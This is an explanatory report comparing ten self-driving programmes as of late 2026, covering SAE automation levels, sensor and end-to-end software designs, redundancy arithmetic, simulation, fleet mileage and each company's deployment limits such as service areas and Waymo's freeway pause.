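# Self-driving programmes compared: capability, deployment assumptions and claims of readiness

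## What is a self-driving programme, and which ones are being compared?

A self-driving programme is one developer's effort to make vehicles drive themselves. It consists of the driving system (sensors, computers and software), the vehicles, the support staff and the plan for using them. Programmes differ greatly in what they offer the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, within areas it has chosen. Tesla, the electric-car maker, runs a smaller service of the same kind and also sells a system that works on most roads but needs a driver to watch the whole time.

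The difference between a driverless taxi and a supervised car may partly reflect how well their software drives. It can also reflect the company's choices about where its vehicles go, who stands by to help them and how much proof it wants before it removes the human driver. Two companies with equally good software could choose differently.

### The driving task and the SAE levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, divides driving into strategic decisions (whether, when and where to go), tactical ones (when to overtake, what speed to choose) and operational ones (small, nearly automatic corrections of steering and braking). The driving task excludes strategic decisions, so a passenger who types in a destination is not driving.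 The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users.

The fallback is the separate job of responding when a part fails or when the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the maker designed the system to drive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may operate only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. When the trip cannot continue, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. These stops vary in quality, but SAE accepts all of them, whether the vehicle halts in its lane, leaves traffic first or returns to the depot.

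A system can drive well and still be unable to perform the fallback, so SAE considers the two separately and bases its six levels on both.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, after an alert or an evident fault | Limited |
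| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) appeared in September. It has new short descriptions of the levels, but there are still six, and they still depend on what the human has to do.

Nearly all the argument about self-driving programmes concerns Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2 the human supervises at all times, watching the road, correcting the system's mistakes and taking over at once when necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, summarises this as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its ODD and handles its own failures, and anyone in the vehicle is a passenger.

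A Level 4 system must perform the fallback without ever relying on a person. A system that can bring itself to a safe stop in most situations, but sometimes needs a person to do it, is Level 3. SAE International rejects the label "partial" Level 4 for such a system, and it also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5.

### Who backs the system up

In a Level 2 car, the backup is the customer, who sits at the wheel and has to notice a mistake before correcting it. Developers who test vehicles or run early taxi services often put an employee in the car as a safety monitor, who can stop it or take over. Once they remove that employee, the remaining human backup is remote.

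Remote staff can do two different jobs. In remote assistance, the system keeps driving and a person gives it information or advice. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and an assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

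SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) classes a vehicle that depends on remote driving as Level 3 and one that gets only remote assistance as Level 4. If a delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself safely before a remote driver takes it home, it is still Level 4 under J3016, because the system had already performed the fallback on its own. Someone watching an empty car go by can't tell whether it relies on remote driving or only remote assistance.

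### What a level records

An SAE level is a statement by the maker about who is responsible for what. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", and holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively establish the level of a given system. Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that US federal guidance of 2016 likewise left manufacturers to determine the level of their own systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, would review the designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

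A Level 3 system stays Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over has fallen asleep. A system that its maker intends for Level 4 is Level 4, not Level 2, even while a test driver sits behind the wheel and corrects it. How well a system performs doesn't affect its level either.

Suppose two companies have systems that make the same mistakes at the same rate and can stop safely without help. One company sells its system to motorists and tells them to watch the road, which makes it Level 2. The other runs its system as a taxi in one city and tells passengers that they may sleep, which makes it Level 4. The levels set minimum abilities, so a Level 2 system can have more than it needs. One vehicle can even offer features at several levels that use much of the same hardware and software. SAE also says that the numbers do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, and the 2026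 edition includes a note that it is not a safety standard.

The level is still informative, because a company that declares Level 4 is claiming that no human needs to be ready to take over, whereas Level 2 leaves the driver responsible. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) treats Waymo's cars as Level 4, while SAE International in 2021 described Tesla's driver-assistance product, Autopilot, as Level 2. Under these definitions, Tesla's newer taxis with nobody at the wheel cannot be Level 2 unless someone is supervising and driving them remotely.

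### Capability, deployment assumptions and readiness

The levels do not measure skill, so comparing programmes requires three more terms. *Capability* is how reliably a system drives without human help under stated conditions. A *deployment assumption* is a company's choice about where and when to use the system, who backs it up, and what risk and proof to accept. *Readiness* is the claim that a system is safe enough, in specific conditions and with specific support, to run with no human driver in the vehicle.

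If a car drives twenty miles across a city without a fault while an employee sits at the wheel and never touches it, the car has shown some capability but not readiness. The employee was the fallback for the whole trip, so the drive gave no evidence of what the car would do alone if a sensor failed. Also, a dangerous mistake that happens once in a hundred thousand miles would almost certainly not happen in those twenty.

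Readiness also depends on more than the software, so it can be judged only for specified driving conditions and support. The same system might be ready for daytime taxi work on mapped streets with remote staff on call, but not for a motorway in snow.

Developers mostly judge for themselves whether their systems are ready. No systematic programme of third-party tests exists for automated vehicles, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent testing led from the University of Michigan. Waymo evaluates readiness through its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, but treats them as a check after the fact.

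### Ten programmes in late 2026

Scale is easier to compare than readiness, though the usual measures are less reliable than they seem. The most important for safety is driverless miles, those with no driver or safety monitor in the vehicle. Waymo had driven 271.3 million of them by the end of June 2026. It calls them "rider-only" miles, a slightly misleading name because the vehicle may be empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from California's regulator showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September; Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger.

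The total is probably too low as well. Waymo attributes all of it to Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But Liu and colleagues report that Waymo was open to the public in ten cities by early 2026, so the miles from the newer cities seem to be missing.

The number of cities a programme serves depends on how a city is defined. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 cities for Waymo on 2 September, a day after *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) gave 13 metropolitan areas. Herger's article also cites Bloomberg's estimates of the local fleets, which range from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco to a few dozen in Denver, so adding a city may mean very little driving. By 20 October, Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

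Waymo says little about the exact size of its fleet. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October, citing a report by Semafor. According to the same report, Waymo was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026. The 8,000 and 20,000 figures are targets, so 4,000 is the figure to compare with other companies' fleets.

Tesla's mileage figures need more care because the company has changed its wording. On 3 September 2026 it announced one million "unsupervised" miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, takes "unsupervised" to mean that no safety monitor was in the vehicle, and gives 380,000 such miles for late July. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous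 Miles*, points out that Tesla did not make clear whether that number includes supervised trips or testing before paid rides began.

Many of the ten million miles must be recent. 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the fleet drives about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times its rate a month and a half earlier. If the rate rose steadily, the fleet would have driven six or seven million miles in that period alone. But this estimate doesn't separate miles driven with a monitor aboard from those driven without one, and the last clearly driverless total is still September's one million.

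Tesla is closing the gap with Waymo in some places. For one week in October, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, while Waymo drove seven times as many as Tesla nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). If Tesla's daily mileage has nearly tripled since then, the national ratio has probably shrunk.

Tesla's fleet is also hard to count. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* cites Reuters figures showing that Texas had 420 registered Tesla autonomous vehicles in early September. Only 45 of them were Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that the state register held 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them on the road. Riders will have missed some cars, so the number in service probably lies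 between those two figures.

The other eight programmes have different business models. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in a vehicle it designed as a taxi from the start. InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race* (2026) lists it among the services already running in June. Apollo Go is the taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Pony.ai and WeRide are Chinese rivals. Aurora automates long-distance freight trucks, so a count of cities is of little use in judging it. Wayve, a British company, and the chip maker Nvidia develop driving systems for vehicles that other companies build. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to carmakers, has long done the same, but plans to launch its own ride-hailing service in 2027.

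| Programme | Type of service | Cities | Fleet | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless taxis | 15 US metropolitan areas, October 2026, per Herger | About 4,000, October 2026, per Stumpf | 271.3 million to June 2026, per Waymo |
| Tesla | Driverless taxis; supervised system for private cars | Cybercab in Austin and Dallas, December 2026, per Kothari | 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas, 518 seen by riders, November 2026, per Hale | 1 million to 3 September 2026, per Dow |
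| Zoox | Driverless taxis | – | – | – |
| Baidu Apollo Go | Driverless taxis | Wuhan and other Chinese cities, 2026, per Liu and colleagues | – | – |
| Pony.ai | Driverless taxis | – | – | – |
| WeRide | Driverless taxis | – | – | – |
| Wayve | Driving software for other companies' vehicles | – | – | – |
| Mobileye | Driving systems for carmakers; own ride-hailing planned for 2027, per InsideEVs | – | – | – |
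| Nvidia | Computers and driving software for carmakers | – | – | – |
| Aurora | Driverless freight trucks | – | – | – |

A dash stands for a missing figure, not for zero, so the table does not rank the ten by size.

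## How do the technical approaches differ?

Every programme has to turn sensor readings into steering and acceleration commands many times a second. Developers disagree about which sensors to fit, whether the car needs a detailed map, and whether to divide the work among several pieces of software or give it all to one. Only a few of these choices have a measured effect on driving, though each developer tends to present its own as the ones that will win.

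### From sensor to steering

In the older, modular design, sensor data pass through separate programs. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths for the car, adds up penalties for collision risk, broken traffic rules and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest total. A controller then works the steering and brakes.

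Engineers can easily trace faults in such a system. If the taxi brakes too late, they can check whether the cyclist was missing from the list or had the wrong predicted path. In a talk transcribed as CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company nevertheless gave up this design because information gets lost between the modules, especially about how uncertain the perception software was, and because somebody has to write down what good driving is. His example is a large puddle on a two-way road. Going round it means entering the oncoming lane, which a rule would normally forbid, though most people would do it on an empty road with a clear view. An engineer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the puddle and another to entering the wrong lane, and do the same for a very large number of similar cases.

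Tesla now uses an end-to-end design, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving actions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. In the simplest kind of training, the developer runs recorded driving through the network, compares its output with what the human driver did, and passes the error back through the whole network, changing every value slightly. Developers don't have to write a definition of a cyclist or specify how strongly the car should avoid a puddle.

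The difficulty is the amount of data. Elluswamy estimates that thirty seconds of video from a Tesla's cameras comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network must reduce to two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration. With so much input, the network can easily learn coincidental patterns. In a later talk, transcribed as CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy gave the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

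An end-to-end network is also hard to debug, so Tesla has it produce extra outputs, such as the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights or an explanation in words. Elluswamy compares these to reasoning traces that engineers can follow back to a mistake. These outputs are useful, but they mainly show what the network can detect. A network could report a cyclist correctly and still base its steering on something else.

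A hybrid design keeps the large trained network but makes some of its intermediate results explicit, so that other software can check them while the car is moving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such design. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects quickly. A slower vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane next to it may be clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the taxi should turn round. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

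According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate software layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This validation layer uses machine learning, not only fixed rules. How much protection it adds depends on where it gets its information. If it relied on the same set of objects as the world decoder, and the cyclist was missing from that set, it would approve a path straight through the cyclist.

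### Which programme uses which design

Wayve, like Tesla, trains a single network for the whole driving task. Nvidia offers carmakers its DRIVE AV software, which in the Mercedes CLA runs an end-to-end system alongside a conventionally programmed safety system, as Tesla North's *Nvidia Announces New Self-Driving AI to Rival Tesla FSD* (2026) reports. Nvidia also publishes Alpamayo, a family of models that produce a path and a written explanation of the decision.

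Mobileye has kept more of the modular design. It builds one perception channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and checks planned manoeuvres against written formulas for safe distances. Zoox uses cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras, and runs a separate collision-avoidance system alongside its main software. Both approaches are therefore closer to Waymo's than to Tesla's.

The taxis of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Most Chinese makers of private cars also combine several types of sensor, according to 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, a machine-written news summary. It puts the price of a lidar unit in the thousands of yuan, low enough for cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan. Cost is therefore a much weaker objection to lidar in ordinary cars in China than it used to be.

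Waymo's and Tesla's systems differ less than the companies' supporters suggest, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo also trains its network end to end, passing training errors back through all the main parts, though many Tesla fans believe Waymo still relies on handwritten rules. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end to end" describes a way of training, so a system trained this way can still have modules. Lee argues that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look very like those of Tesla and Wayve.

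Lee also suspects Tesla and Wayve of playing down the modules in their systems because investors like the idea of one simple network. Wayve's architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Lee could find no details about it.

Lee is convincing about the handwritten rules. In June 2026, Elluswamy was still telling an audience that every other company seemed to be taking the modular approach, which describes Waymo poorly and Wayve even less accurately. Real differences remain, though. Vision-language models can be slow and can misjudge where things are, so Waymo has a fast component to compensate. Its engineers can test that component alone by comparing the objects it reports with those actually present. The validation layer is another difference, since Elluswamy's 2025 talk mentions no separate program that can veto a path.

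Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Lee that a single network of this sort is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Tesla has since expanded a driverless taxi service that uses one. The disagreement is now about whether such a network can drive safely and at scale, which can't be settled by comparing architectures.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, which lets software read signs and tell a red light from a green one. The camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from apparent size, perspective and how things shift between frames. Cameras work poorly when the sun shines into them, in low light, and when fog, dust or dirt obscures the view.

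Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the reflections. Light takes about 200 billionths of a second to reach an object 30 metres away and return, and the system builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings from many such timings. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. However, it can't detect colour, and fog or heavy rain scatters the laser.

Radar measures distance using reflected radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does. The frequency of the reflected wave also changes with the relative speed of the object, so radar measures that speed directly. Its picture is coarse, and a simple radar can have trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign above the road. Signals that bounce off several surfaces can also make radar detect objects that do not exist.

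Some programmes add a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights prepared in advance. Waymo treats the map as one more input, useful in poor visibility and at complicated junctions, and says the map lets the computer concentrate on whatever is new. Maps go out of date as roads change, so Waymo updates its maps continuously, and its network also works out the road layout as the car drives. Tesla's network also takes in maps and navigation, but not high-definition maps.

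Elluswamy argues that this helps the system to generalise. He says Tesla first released its supervised system in China without having trained it on any Chinese data, and he showed videos of cars reversing along narrow mountain roads to let others pass. The videos are good evidence that the software can handle unfamiliar roads, but they don't show how often it makes mistakes, and every car had a driver to correct it. A map also affects how quickly a service can expand, since someone has to prepare it before the service opens.

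### Cameras alone, or several sensors?

The best-known argument for cameras alone is that people drive with their eyes. A camera-only car is also cheaper, which helps a company build a large fleet and gather data from it. Elon Musk has often made the technical argument that sensors can conflict. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera does not, the system must choose which to rely on and may choose wrongly. 试驾备忘录 adds that Tesla developed a high-precision radar and put it in some cars, then dropped it on the grounds that it made the combined signal noisier.

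Waymo argues for using several types of sensor because they have different strengths and can compensate for one another. Radar can still track a vehicle through heavy fog when cameras can't, and lidar measures the exact geometry that a camera has to estimate. Waymo says its experience of more than 200 million miles has settled the case for using several types. That mileage shows that a car with all three sensors can operate without a driver. It doesn't show whether the same software could have done so with fewer, and Waymo has not published that comparison.

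The best evidence about how cameras fail comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the supervised system it sells to car owners. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras were no longer working well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

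Tesla has since worked on an update to its detection software that, by its own analysis, might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company also announced a method called "direct photon counting", which it said would eliminate the glare problem, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. 试驾备忘录 reports that FSD version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed better in bad weather.

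Nine crashes are very few for a system in more than two million cars, although NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to some under-reporting. The investigation alleges only that the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver in time. It hasn't established that radar would have prevented the crashes. A camera-only car that reliably slowed down when its view got worse might be safe, though the slowing might sometimes annoy passengers. This ability matters even more in a driverless taxi because there is nobody to warn.

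However, NHTSA is pursuing the question of radar. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, it demands everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but the document could be a study of old software or an argument that Tesla later rejected for good reasons.

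### Why two channels are less safe than they look

Supporters of several sensors often rely on a simple calculation, which Mobileye has used to justify its two perception channels. Suppose each channel has a serious failure once in 10,000 hours, so that the chance in any one hour is 1/10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

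or once in 100 million hours. At 30 mph, that is three billion miles. The result is attractive because a company can realistically test each channel for tens of thousands of hours, but could never test the whole car for 100 million.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Bad weather can make that second probability much larger than 1/10,000.

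Suppose that one hour in a hundred is foggy, that neither channel ever fails in clear weather, and that each fails in one foggy hour in a hundred. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 hours overall. In fog, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, and because only a hundredth of all hours are foggy, the overall chance is 1/1,000,000. Double failures are a hundred times as common as in the simple calculation because fog makes both channels worse at the same time, even though neither influences the other.

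A second channel adds much less safety when both channels can fail from the same cause. If each channel fails about once in 10,000 hours, and one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other channel, both fail together about once in 100,000 hours. The second channel then makes the car only about ten times safer, instead of the 10,000 times expected if the channels failed independently.

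Besides weather, two channels may fail together because they share a power supply, or because they were trained on similar data and both miss an object that was rare in it. Both may also detect a pedestrian correctly but pass the information to the same planner, which then predicts the pedestrian's movement wrongly. Using sensors with different physics, such as a camera and a radar, reduces shared failures in fog and glare but does not correct a wrong prediction.

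Tesla's cars have a different kind of redundancy. Each car has two main chips with separate power supplies and their own copies of the neural networks. The chips check each other, and if one breaks, the other can drive. This offers little protection against glare, because two copies of the same network will probably make the same mistake when given the same washed-out image.

Adding a channel also has a drawback, so Musk's objection has some merit. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it will miss fewer real obstacles, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. Two channels with one false alarm each per 10,000 hours would together produce one about every 5,000 hours. If the car brakes only when both do, false alarms become rare, but it will miss any obstacle that either channel misses. Modern systems instead use a network trained to weigh the sensors against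 each other according to the conditions, so whether an extra sensor helps depends on how good that network is.

### Fleet data and simulation

Most driving is uneventful, so the companies work hard to find the rare moments that are worth training on. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars. Elluswamy speaks of 500 years' worth of driving, more than the company could store, from which it selects useful clips. To find them, Tesla looks for set triggers, runs small networks that search for particular situations, and compares its model's predictions with what then happened. Many of the clips come from cars with a person driving.

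Waymo once depended on data from manual driving too, but its driverless miles now far outnumber its manual ones. A program called the Critic searches the driverless data for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the system on them and tests the new version in simulation before release. The company considers driverless experience irreplaceable, because a person behind the wheel may resolve a situation before the system has to deal with it. Tesla's data probably cover a wider range of roads, while Waymo's show more directly what happens when nobody intervenes. Neither company has shown how much its kind of data improves the driving.

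Simulation lets developers try things that would be dangerous on the road. The simplest method is to replay a recording and see what the new software would have done. But if the simulated taxi brakes, the car behind it still moves as it did in the recording. In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react, so each decision affects what happens next. Elluswamy says that a model can look excellent on recordings and still drive poorly.

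Developers can build a simulation by reconstructing a recorded street in three dimensions, but the images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. Waymo and Tesla now both use networks that generate the missing views. Waymo (2026) based its World Model on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind system that produces interactive scenes, and adapted it to generate lidar data as well as video. The model can simulate a taxi encountering a tornado or an elephant. Tesla's simulator generates video for eight cameras at once. In one recorded drive, a customer had intervened because the car passed too close to someone walking a dog at night. Engineers replayed the clip with newer software, and the car left more room.

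A generated scene has to be realistic in the ways that matter for driving, which is hard to confirm for very rare events. Waymo's announcement includes impressive pictures but no figures for how closely its simulated lidar data matches real lidar data.

A simulator may have the same gaps as the driving software it tests. Tesla trains its simulator on the same data as its driving network, and Waymo derives its driving software, its simulator and its Critic from one underlying model. If all three of Waymo's systems share a gap, the simulator may never produce the dangerous situation and the Critic may not detect it, even though the company describes the Critic as a way to stop the driving software from "grading its own homework". Real driving is therefore still needed to check for gaps that the systems share.

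### The limits of the computer in the car

The best models are too large to run in a vehicle. Waymo and Nvidia both train a large "teacher" model in the data centre and then train a smaller "student" to imitate it, a process called distillation. Nvidia's largest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters and needs more than 70 gigabytes of memory in one tested configuration. Nvidia (2026) says the Alpamayo models are teachers not meant to run in cars. A teacher's test score therefore doesn't measure how well the student in the car drives.

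Tesla's older cars show how much the computer matters. In April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla installed from 2019 to early 2023, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Quartz (2026) reported that about four million cars would need new computers and cameras. Tesla had assured customers for years that software updates would be enough.

Musk named memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a computer's memory and its processor, as the main obstacle to unsupervised driving in older Teslas. The computer has to read the network's values from memory each time it processes new pictures, so low bandwidth means a smaller network or slower reactions. Hardware 4 has eight times the bandwidth of the older computer. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* describes a plan to convert the old cars in small factories in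 major cities. Until that happens, results from Tesla's newer cars are no evidence that the older ones could drive without supervision, even though both carry the FSD name.

### Which differences have measured effects?

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), one of the few direct comparisons of approaches, tested whether a driving model does better if it writes out a chain of causes before choosing a path. The model that did this planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In closed-loop simulation, its car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. (Nvidia's product page gives 35% for close encounters, which appears to be the off-road figure.) The model also ran in a real car on city streets with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

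The written explanations call for some caution, because they evidently did not always match the system's actions before further training improved the match by 37%. Accepting language as an input also creates new hazards. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it, so the system must be able to recognise and refuse unsafe instructions.

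Changes to the base model and training seem to have improved Nvidia's Alpamayo models more than added size did. On Nvidia's closed-loop test, the first 10-billion-parameter model scored 0.73, and its successor, the same size, scored 1.37. The successor had a newer base model and additional training by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The 34-billion-parameter model then scored 1.50, but the margins of error are wide enough that this last gain may be due to chance. Nvidia tested its own models in simulation, so the results are better evidence about the value of a training method than about safety on the road.

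Most of the other disputed choices have no published comparison of this kind. Waymo and Tesla differ in sensors, maps, software, training data and where they drive, so even a reliable difference between their crash rates would not show which choice was responsible. A fair test of lidar would run the same software on the same roads with and without it, retraining the network for each set of sensors.

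Tesla may already have data close to a comparison of performance with and without radar, because its cars had both radar and cameras before it began dropping radar in 2021. NHTSA has asked the company for any tests in poor visibility from before and after that change, and for any comparisons of how the different configurations performed.

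## What does each programme assume about deployment?

Besides choosing sensors and software, every developer makes five decisions about deployment: where and under what conditions the system will drive (its ODD); who catches the system's failures; in what order to expand; what evidence it needs before removing the human from the driver's seat; and who pays for the equipment and who is responsible for crashes. Waymo and Tesla disagree about many of these decisions, but their driverless taxis are now more alike than you would expect from the companies' arguments.

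### Where, when and in what weather

Tesla gives its taxis a very broad ODD. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews, the ODD covers all public roads, including freeways and rural roads, at any hour and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes heavy rain, flooding, icy or snowy roads and hurricane-strength winds. When Tesla expects such weather, the taxis accept no new rides, and any taxi already on the road should pull over, park and wait for support staff. These were the limits in August 2025. Tesla issued a new edition of the plan in April 2026.

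Passengers get a much smaller service. In September 2026, a Cybercab rider in Austin said a ten-minute trip had become a 70-minute detour because the taxi still could not use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). A company can keep its vehicles well inside their ODD. On its help page *Robotaxi*, Tesla tells riders to enter a destination within the service area shown in the app. Tesla can also shrink that area at short notice. For example, if a fire crew phones to report a closed road, Tesla keeps its taxis at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour.

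A larger service area on a robotaxi app's map is weak evidence of a more capable system, because riders may not be able to book trips throughout it. Tesla opened in San Antonio on 9 November with 274 square miles, more than four times Waymo's 59, according to figures from the tracking site Robotaxi Tracker cited in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026). Schock adds that riders in other Texan cities could often book only part of the advertised area. The tracker's creator said that Tesla's Houston map included downtown spots the company would not serve, and the app quoted 40 minutes for a trip of two blocks (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*).

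Tesla would prefer not to publish its ODDs. In comments to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Tesla (2026) argued that they can reveal how a car reacts when it leaves its ODD and how it reaches a minimal risk condition. It added that another state agency already posts descriptions for companies with permits. Tesla has a fair reason to withhold some engineering details, but a list of the roads, hours and weather its cars are designed for would reveal very little about them.

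Waymo advertises service around the clock. Its service areas vary widely in size. In October 2026 it served only 24 square miles of Las Vegas, and in the same month it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five other cities. Its most important limit now is its pause on all US freeway operations. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

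On 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) adds that nobody was hurt in the construction zone, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides everywhere else, without saying for how long, but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

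California had no power over Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so the company made its own, cautious choice to stop there. But it did so because of a weakness in the driving. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and it began restoring the rides in July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). Whatever Waymo changed in between did not prevent the same mistake from happening again.

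### Two orders of expansion

Waymo starts driverless service in a small area and then expands it. In San Antonio it has operated without a human driver since February 2026, at first for selected riders, and it opened the service to everyone in October. In Las Vegas it offered airport trips to existing riders before new ones. Preparation can take years. Waymo is already investing in facilities in Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first passengers in 2028.

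Tesla started with a supervised system that customers could use almost anywhere, and planned to remove the supervisor later. But it has removed the supervisor one area at a time. Its Austin taxi service began in June 2025 with safety monitors. In April 2026, only four to 12 of its roughly 80 cars there ran without a monitor, according to Electrek (2026). That month Tesla also began service in Houston, in about 24 square miles of suburbs nearly 14 miles from downtown. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) notes that Tesla's rivals in Houston had not begun in the suburbs.

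James reports that by September most of Tesla's taxis outside the San Francisco Bay Area had no monitor. On 3 November the company added Fort Worth and counted eight cities in Texas, Florida and California (闫, 2026, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*). Schock calls San Antonio, which opened six days later, the eighth city. The counts agree if Schock excludes the Bay Area, where every car still has a driver. Kothari reports that in December Tesla extended its Austin service area to two northern suburbs and announced that the Cybercab would enter service in Miami on the 10th.

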